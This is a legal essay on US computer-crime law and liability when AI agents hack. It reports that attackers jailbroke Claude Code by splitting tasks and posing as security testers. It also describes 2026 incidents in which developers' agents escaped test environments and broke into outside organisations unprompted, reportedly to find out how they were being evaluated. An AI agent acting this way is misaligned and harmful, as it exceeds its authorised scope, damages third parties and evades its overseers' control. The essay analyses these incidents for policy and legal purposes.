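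The subsection ends by barring any claim under it for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. When Congress added this bar in 2001, it most obviously protected companies whose buggy products had let hackers in. It now also covers companies whose products do the hacking, so a business that loses its data to a criminal's AI agent can't use the CFAA to sue the developer for careless safeguards. The business can still try a negligence claim under state law.

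### Offences aimed at tools

The CFAA barely regulates hacking tools. Its rule on passwords and "similar information" probably doesn't cover a program that finds its own way into a computer.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has joined, requires members to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if they intend it to be used that way. The article exempts authorised testing of systems. The drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove that a program had none. Members can opt out of most of the article, and the United States did so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

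Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime is nearly identical. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States was not among them. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and does not appear to be in force yet.

Britain has the broadest of these rules. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it for computer crime. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for that purpose, even if the supplier doesn't want it to be. An article includes any program or electronic data, so model weights qualify, and a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards presumably does too. The maximum sentence is two years.

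A general-purpose model in its original form is almost certainly not one of these tools under the two treaties, because nobody designed it primarily for intrusion, however good at intrusion it may be. The word "adapted" could cover some modified models. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could buy in 2023 and that its sellers advertised on hacking forums for writing malware and fraudulent emails, would be a fairly easy case. A person who removes the refusals from an open-weight model has a better defence, since the result will answer every kind of question and not only questions about hacking. A model that a security firm trains to find software flaws raises the same difficulty that export officials had with intrusion software.

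The British offence of supplying is the bigger risk for the company in Case B, which publishes a model's weights. Unlike section 842(p), the offence doesn't require the company to know which of a million downloaders will misuse the model. Criminal use is likely, and perhaps certain, if the "article" is the model as a whole, but if each download is a separate article, hardly any will be used in a crime. The second reading seems better, because the first would criminalise anyone who publishes a popular security tool. Under official guidance, British prosecutors should also ask whether an article is widely available through legitimate channels and has ordinary lawful uses. No AI developer appears to have faced this charge.

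### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. They included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

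Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check this account. The legal analysis would be much the same if the agent had done only half the work.

Each person who directed the campaign is an easy defendant:

- They intended the access, because they picked the organisations and sent the agent after them. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it personally, so a burglar can't escape by sending a small child through the window.
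- They had no permission and knew it. The cover story is good evidence of this, since people who claim to be authorised testers evidently understand that they need authorisation.
- Where the agent copied data, the offence under (a)(2) is complete. Where it failed, the CFAA also punishes attempts. Anthropic said that the agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and that would not help the people who had sent it to get them.
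- They worked as a group, so prosecutors could add conspiracy.

The difficulty is practical. American prosecutors have charged Chinese state hackers before, and very few of them have ever appeared in an American court.

The case against Anthropic under the same provisions is weak. The company did not intend anyone to access these computers, and its customers lied about what they were doing. That rules out (a)(2) and the two damage offences with lower mental elements, because all three require intentional access. Aiding and abetting would require proof that Anthropic wanted the attacks to succeed, but it closed the accounts as it found them. As in Case A, a company that found out and kept serving the customer would be in a worse position.

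### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the espionage case, it hardly matters who "accesses" the computer when a person gives the order and a company's model chooses each step. A court had to answer that question in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this in its store, and told the company again afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

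In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that accessing a website against the operator's wishes may be illegal even if the account holder has agreed to it, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises a strong precedent for her finding, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their passwords with it. But the injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

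On 4 August 2026 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges threw the injunction out. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That means a person, and the assistant is a tool.
2. Under *Van Buren*, to access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, because everything passes through the user's machine.
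3. The person who enters Amazon's computers is therefore the user, with the assistant's help.
4. Courts must resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might also make criminals of ordinary shoppers, as people who had helped Perplexity to break in.

The first step is right, but its support is odd. The opinion cites a definition of "whoever" from the federal firearms chapter, even though the CFAA has its own definition of "person", which ends with "legal or other entity". A lawyer might argue that an AI agent is an "other entity", but the argument would probably fail because the rest of the list consists of people, companies and institutions.

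The second step can't be the whole test. Criminals often attack a computer through one they have taken over from a stranger, so that their own machine never touches the victim's, yet nobody doubts that they have accessed the victim's computer. Perplexity's case differs because the user asked for the shopping to be done. The court left open whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains entry.

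The ruling helps prosecutors when applied to the espionage campaign. Much like Comet, Claude Code normally runs on the customer's computer and takes instructions from a model on the developer's servers. On the court's reasoning, the agent is the hacker's tool, so the hacker cannot blame it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that the remaining challenge is to identify the person who did the accessing, and that is far harder when nobody ordered a break-in.

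### What the court left open

The panel ruled on the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and a similar Californian statute, on an early record, and stressed that it was not creating a general law of AI agents. It did not address whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. As the law firm ZwillGen notes, it also didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 of losses.

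The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. Many newer agents instead work on a virtual computer in the developer's data centre and contact websites from there. Ropes & Gray warn that this design may produce a different result. The shopper would notice no difference, so it seems strange for a hacking offence to depend on where the software runs.

Before the decision, Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, had proposed another test. As *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes it, someone who uses another person's login shares that person's authorisation only while acting as their agent. Comet would pass when it buys the toilet paper its user asked for, but would fail if Perplexity used the same login to collect Amazon's prices for itself. This looks like a better test than the location of a server, though adopting it would require the Ninth Circuit to rethink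 *Power Ventures*.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then rewrote its complaint and now alleges that Perplexity made a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by data from its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

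At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had trimmed the suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). So Perplexity has not won the case, and new facts about how its product works could still change the answer on access.

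### Do platforms lose too much?

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that retailers and publishers now face traffic from AI agents that no statute lets them bar. In comments on McCarthy's (2026) post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's clear refusal of access. He says server owners need some power to refuse access so they can fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they should have.

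McCarthy welcomes the decision, as does the digital-rights group EFF, which had argued in the case that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. Platforms still have other remedies. The Ninth Circuit expressly said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument against hiQ on appeal but later won on breach of contract and obtained $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Platforms can also use technical barriers, and Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from its shop.

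The contract remedy is awkward, however, because the people who agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers, and few retailers want to sue their customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to users, not to companies like Perplexity, and that Amazon suspended customers' accounts before changing its mind.

The ruling may increase the customers' legal risk, since it treats them as the ones who access the site. The Justice Department's policy makes it unlikely that a shopper who ignores a clear ban on agents would be prosecuted, but it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

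Platforms have lost something of value, but Amazon's theory looks worse, because any website owner could use it to expose the maker of an unwelcome product to a federal hacking charge by sending a letter. Congress could give platforms a narrower right to refuse AI agents, with civil damages but no prison sentence.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months before the Ninth Circuit ruled. Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, the wire fraud and identity fraud statutes, and all other applicable criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or to further another crime during such an intrusion. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents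 to obtain data unlawfully, where someone later uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* points out that the order creates no new offences. A president could not create one without Congress, but the order can still affect which cases prosecutors take and which charges they choose. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to five for a first offence of computer fraud under (a)(4), so prosecutors have good reason to charge both when someone uses AI to commit fraud.

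The order treats developers differently. Section 3 sets up a voluntary arrangement for them to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

To convict an operator under (a)(2) when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer unprompted, a prosecutor would have to prove that the operator intended the access. Section 4 might seem to cover this operator, who has, in ordinary English, employed an AI agent that obtained data unlawfully, but the Attorney General can enforce only the crimes that Congress has enacted.

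## When an AI agent breaks in without being told to

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into another organisation's computers. According to the companies, nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. These incidents are real versions of Case C, except that in each one the developer was also the operator.

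### The intrusions

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and kept them in an environment with almost no internet access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) dates the escape from that environment to 9 July and the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to 11 July. The agents carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the intrusion.

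The agents had a lawful assignment but took an unlawful shortcut. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Soham Mehta, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a Congressional Internet Caucus event that the agents were after information about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Mehta also said the episode happened during a training run that lasted from May to July, not in a short test. The length matters legally because staff who oversee a run for two months have more chances to notice trouble than staff who run a test for a few days.

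OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic found that several Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the faulty tests went back to April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover the problem.

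Less is public about the other two developers. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration after a model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google made a similar disclosure, according to an Associated Press report carried in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*

OpenAI's list kept growing. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions an Australian government website containing health information, attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations. The law firm also describes a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of free software, which had to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, and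 OpenAI said it was investigating. If the researchers are right, Hugging Face was not the first case, although that alone doesn't prove that OpenAI knew in July about the RubyGems attack.

### The CFAA applied to Hugging Face

The most natural charge is (a)(2), the offence of accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Hugging Face | Met? |
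|---|---|---|
| A "person", which includes a company | OpenAI ran the agents | Yes |
| Access to a protected computer | The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | Yes, if the agents' access counts as OpenAI's |
| No authorisation | Hugging Face had not agreed to it | Yes |
| Information obtained | The agents broke in to get information | Probably |
| Intent to access | Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to Hugging Face | No, on the facts known so far |

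The second row is easier to resolve here than in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping assistant as its user's tool and left open when the company behind it might gain entry. OpenAI was both the company behind the agents and their user, so treating them as the user's tool would make them OpenAI's tool.

The last row probably decides the case. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be a big stretch to say the companies intended any of this, and that an agent's own intention would be hard to attribute to them. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands today. The department's charging policy is another obstacle, because it requires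 awareness at the time of the access, and OpenAI appears to have learned of it only afterwards.

As of that Associated Press report, the FBI had not announced any investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government can't punish someone who built a model lawfully if a criminal later changed it. OpenAI fits neither description, because it did not build its models to commit crimes and cannot point to a criminal who altered them. Patel was also discussing how to use the bureau's resources, not what the statute covers. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, which leaves open whether anyone has.

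### Whether recklessness is enough

Cohen and colleagues, who defend companies in such cases, think (a)(5)(B) could avoid the problem, because recklessness about the damage is enough for that offence. They argue that a company may have disregarded a known risk if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards, assigns the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some internet access.

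That may well be reckless, but the argument stretches the wording of the provision, which covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and who, "as a result of such conduct, recklessly causes damage". The recklessness concerns the damage, which must result from a break-in that the person intended. A similar law about roads would cover a driver who steers round a barrier onto a closed road and recklessly knocks down a wall, but not one who recklessly parks on a hill without the handbrake, so that the empty car rolls past the barrier and hits the same wall.

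The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on both involve defendants who intended to gain access, even though they did not intend what happened next. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim go ahead over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had chosen to send the update. Robert Morris likewise meant his 1988 program to enter other people's computers. There is no evidence that OpenAI's staff intended to get into Hugging Face, which limits how far these precedents apply.

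A prosecutor might invoke transferred intent, the old rule that someone who shoots at one person and hits another has still intended to kill. But OpenAI wanted its models to break into test targets that it was allowed to attack, so there was no criminal intent to transfer.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes for a company that tests its agents recklessly. He may be thinking of other laws, but if he means (a)(5)(B), the same difficulty applies.

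Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA by arguing recklessness or foreseeability. But section 1030(g) allows a claim only against someone who has violated the statute, so the missing intent defeats the lawsuit too. The subsection also bars claims that OpenAI designed its software negligently.

### What a company knows after the first incident

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it didn't know its agents could do this. He thinks a company that lets it happen again after a second, third or fourth incident is acting at least knowingly. Alston & Bird takes a more cautious view in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The firm thinks intent is very hard to prove when an intrusion is truly a surprise, but that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the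 analysis.

Kajunju is right that the incidents change what companies know, but they know it about their agents in general. Suppose that one training run in 10,000 ends with a break-in and a company carries out 50,000 runs a year. (Both numbers are invented.) It should expect about five break-ins, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The company is practically certain that its agents will break into somebody's computer this year, yet for any single run it can be 99.99 per cent confident that they won't. Whether it "knows" therefore depends on whether a court looks at the whole year or at the run that went wrong. Courts usually look at the particular event. For example, a car-hire firm isn't charged with speeding, even though it is practically certain that some of its customers will speed this year.

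Even proving knowledge might not be enough, because the hacking offences require intent to access. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2) in 1986, partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files. Alston & Bird expect the doctrine of wilful blindness to matter when a company avoids finding out how its agents get their results, but the doctrine substitutes for knowledge and doesn't obviously establish intent.

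Repeated incidents do prove recklessness. Conscious disregard of repeated warnings was enough to convict Marjorie Knoller, the Californian dog owner. If the CFAA had a similar rule for break-ins, OpenAI's legal position would have become much worse between July and September. Under the current statute, a tenth accidental intrusion is about as hard to prosecute as the first, unless a jury infers from the pattern that the company wanted the intrusions.

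### Treating the agent as an employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for liability before senators. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face attack would turn them into something like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's confession.

The substitution matters because, under federal law, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's state of mind counts as the company's. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, and a company usually can't escape it by showing that it had told the employee not to commit the crime. So if an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to get better results on an OpenAI project, prosecutors could probably have convicted both the engineer and the company.

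But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an employee. Dickinson Wright, the law firm, thinks this hurts companies, since they can't claim that a tool acted for its own purposes. That seems right for contracts, but the same rule helps companies when a crime requires intent. If an employee breaks in, the law can attribute both the act and the guilty mind to the company, whereas a tool has no intent to attribute. A court could convict by Ohm's route only if it accepted something like Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat some AI conduct as intentional.

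The substitution also gives different results for different incidents. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. A human tester given the same assurance might honestly have believed that every computer within reach was part of the exercise, and would then have a good defence. OpenAI's agents are harder to excuse this way if Mehta is right that they went to Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was evaluating them.

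Civil courts have already held companies responsible for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but the customer didn't have to prove that anyone at the airline had a guilty mind. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that an employer's "agent" had discriminated against him, but the agent was the company that supplied the hiring software rather than the software itself.

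California has gone further by statute. According to Alston & Bird, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't avoid civil liability there solely because the system acted autonomously. A plaintiff must still prove everything else the claim requires, including that the company knew about the access if knowledge is required.

### Negligence, lawsuits and regulators

Negligence doesn't require intent or knowledge. According to Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official who spoke on the same panel as Mehta, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Causation looks easy for Hugging Face to show. Whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions would depend on how well it isolated the agents, how closely it monitored them and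 how quickly it reacted, all of which the panel questioned.

Duty and injury are less certain. Many American states limit negligence claims for financial loss when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, and most of the cost of a break-in is the money spent investigating it. A judge might treat corrupted data as damaged property, but would be less likely to treat data that was only copied that way.

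Product liability is another possibility. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. But product liability generally applies to things a company sells or distributes, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Negligence fits better because it can apply even when a company hasn't sold or distributed anything.

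In one of two lawsuits against OpenAI that Dickinson Wright describes, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law. Both laws generally allow private claims only by those who have suffered a loss, so an organisation that sues over an attack on someone else's servers has to explain how it was harmed. Most offences under the computer-crime statute also require knowing access, which is a less demanding standard than intent. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards.

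Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law. The state has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, from advertising ChatGPT as safe, and from offering it to minors in Florida. Much of this has little to do with break-ins. But a consumer protection claim can focus on what the company told the public about its product, in which case the state doesn't need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended an agent to hack anything. Both suits were still pending in early November.

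The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, again without proving intent. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). The FTC usually can't fine a developer for a first offence involving an unauthorised hack, although some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that it could. It can order a company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Given how many incidents OpenAI has reported, such an order could be useful.

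An operator that buys its agents from another company may also be bound by terms that shift liability onto it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest developers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can decide which of the two companies ultimately pays, but they don't bind the owner of the computer the agent broke into, who never agreed to them.

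### The September hearing

Ohm was speaking on 30 September 2026 at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that AI agents are products and that a company that makes them recklessly should be responsible for the harm they cause, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

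Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm expected criminal law to play a limited role, because hacking offences require intent, and legislators wrote that requirement with humans in mind. He preferred state tort law and the FTC's powers, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he also suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The CFAA already allows lawsuits, so the useful change would be to remove the need to prove an intentional break-in first.

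Other witnesses focused on finding out what agents are doing. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies frontier models, said that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as employees during development, and companies to preserve their models' written reasoning. Such records would also be evidence in court of what a company could have noticed and when.

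Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would change the law in three ways, according to a summary by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology:

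1. Provisions of the CFAA would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss".
2. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

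Suppose a freight company in Ohio buys an AI agent and asks it to find out what its competitors charge. The agent could read their public websites, but instead it breaks into one competitor's server and copies a price list. Under current law, the company has probably committed no federal crime, because it didn't intend the access. Under the bill, it would matter whether the company ran the agent recklessly. A prosecutor would have a good case if the agent had tried something similar the week before and the company had ignored the alert, but a weak one if it was the agent's first day and there had been no warning.

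That assumes the recklessness has to be the operator's. Read literally, the phrase MeriTalk uses refers to the agent's recklessness, so a court would have to decide whether software can consciously disregard a risk. The operator might then be guilty just for knowingly running an agent, which would be close to strict liability. Hawley probably means the operator's recklessness, since he has said users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". The bill should specify whose recklessness counts, because that could determine whether an operator goes to prison.

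The developer's part of the bill departs further from existing law. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be guilty without realising what its agent was capable of. Hawley's earlier description, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, was narrower, covering companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct. The two versions would have much the same effect on the largest developers, who test their models' hacking skills before release, often publish the results, and could hardly deny knowing about those skills. Their guilt would depend almost entirely on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

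A jury would find that question difficult in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards on purpose, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. It relied on the isolated environment instead. If isolation counts as a safeguard, the jury would have to decide whether this isolation was good enough, knowing that it had failed. If only the model's own refusals count, every serious test of hacking ability would violate the bill, which would discourage companies from measuring the danger the bill is meant to reduce.

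Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard and the risk assessment behind it, because a documented analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. The record could also help the prosecution, since a memo that identifies the risk of escape proves that the company knew about it. The memo therefore protects the company only if the precautions it describes were sensible and staff followed them.

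The third change is the easiest to defend, because a court order can stop a dangerous practice before there is a victim and doesn't send anyone to prison. But according to MeriTalk's summary, this power is tied to hacking offences, so how far it applies in Case C would depend on how the first two parts define those offences.

### Objections to the bill

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making car manufacturers liable when robbers use one of their cars to get away. The conservative site argues that liability for a hack should fall on the people who commit it, and that heavy penalties would slow American companies down in a race with China. The comparison works for misuse, where a person commits the crime. It might also be a fair objection to the developer's duty, since that duty could apply when a criminal deliberately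 uses an agent with weak safeguards. But it doesn't fit the July attack, which the agent carried out without anyone telling it to.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave the Associated Press another animal comparison, a tiger whose owner didn't lock the cage, though he wasn't sure that the models were that dangerous. The comparison implies stricter liability than he may have realised, because in American tort law the owner of a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked.

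Bailey doubted that changing the law to cover these hacks would help, because statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could try to address this by making it an offence to recklessly cause unauthorised access by any means, which would cover both AI agents and computer worms. It would then have to protect legitimate security researchers, who run software that might escape their control, as diplomats did when they revised the controls on intrusion software.

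Another question is whether careless engineering should be a crime at all. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison, a threat they would certainly take seriously. Speakers at the October panel warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. They added that responsibility is harder to assign when several people have modified an open model. The "developer" under the bill might then be the company that trained the model, the person who removed its safeguards, or the person who turned it into an agent. A company that published weights in good faith could hardly maintain safeguards in copies it no longer controls.

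RedState expected no such proposal to pass in the current Congress, and the Act had not become law by early November.

### Civil alternatives

Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin had already introduced a bill that uses only civil law, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. At least two teenagers had by then killed themselves following conversations with chatbots. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups and attorneys general sue developers over faulty design, missing warnings and similar defects. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

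On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both proposals focus on compensating the victim, whereas Hawley and Murphy also want to punish the company.

| In Case C | CFAA today | AI Agent Accountability Act, as announced | AI LEAD Act |
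|---|---|---|---|
| Has the operator committed a crime? | Only if it intended the access | Yes, if it ran the agent knowingly and was reckless | Not covered |
| Has the developer? | Only if it intended the access | Yes, if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Not covered |
| Can the victim sue the developer? | Only if the developer violated the statute | Probably, on the same conditions | Yes, if the system was defective or lacked proper warnings |
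| Can the victim sue the operator? | Only if the operator violated the statute | Not clear from the summary | Only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system |
| What if both companies were careful? | No liability | Probably none | Possibly, if a court finds the system unreasonably dangerous |

The last row would become more important if safeguards improved and agents still occasionally broke in. Ohm's proposal for strict liability would make the companies pay even if they had been careful. As LaCasse describes it, though, the proposal would apply only to serious physical injury or death. It would cover the crashed emergency room in Hawley's example, if a patient died, but not the break-in at Hugging Face. The October panel also discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Such insurance would guarantee that money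 was available without anyone having to prove a crime.

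## Why no body of law covers AI systems with unintended goals

Congress needed the bills of autumn 2026 because no older statute covered AI agents that break into computers unprompted. Some explanations for this gap depend on how criminal law, control lists and treaties work, and others on which disasters happened first. All of them have exceptions, because governments already regulate many dangerous things that have no guilty mind, including tigers, reactors and genetically modified maize.

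### Criminal law needs a mind and a person to punish

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the legal system always directs its commands at human beings. It regulates companies by regulating the people who act for them. An animal can't break the law, even by mauling someone, and a New York appeals court relied on that point in 2014 when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person.

Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical version of this argument in an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. For example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two human guardians speak for it. An AI agent, by contrast,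 acts without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable person responsible for it.

Neither point stops a court from making somebody pay for harm. Strict liability already applies to the owners of tigers, and it doesn't require a court to determine what the tiger intended. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* groups these owners with people who blast with dynamite.

Under the more lenient traditional rule for ordinary pets, an owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was unusually dangerous. An operator whose AI agent has already broken into one company's systems is in much the same position as the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone.

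A criminal case, *United States v. Park* (1975), tests the explanation better than civil damages do. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats got into the chain's food warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the contamination, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined $250, and courts have mostly tolerated such offences where the penalties are light. Still, the case shows that criminal law can apply without proof of intent if a legislature names a danger and decides who must prevent it. Congress has done this for contaminated food but not for computer break-ins by software.

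### Who should answer for the agent

Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to the standard of a reasonable person, even where the law normally requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

They justify this by arguing that the law considers a defendant's state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that his messages could frighten someone. Without that rule, people might be too nervous to speak freely, but an AI program has no such freedom to protect.

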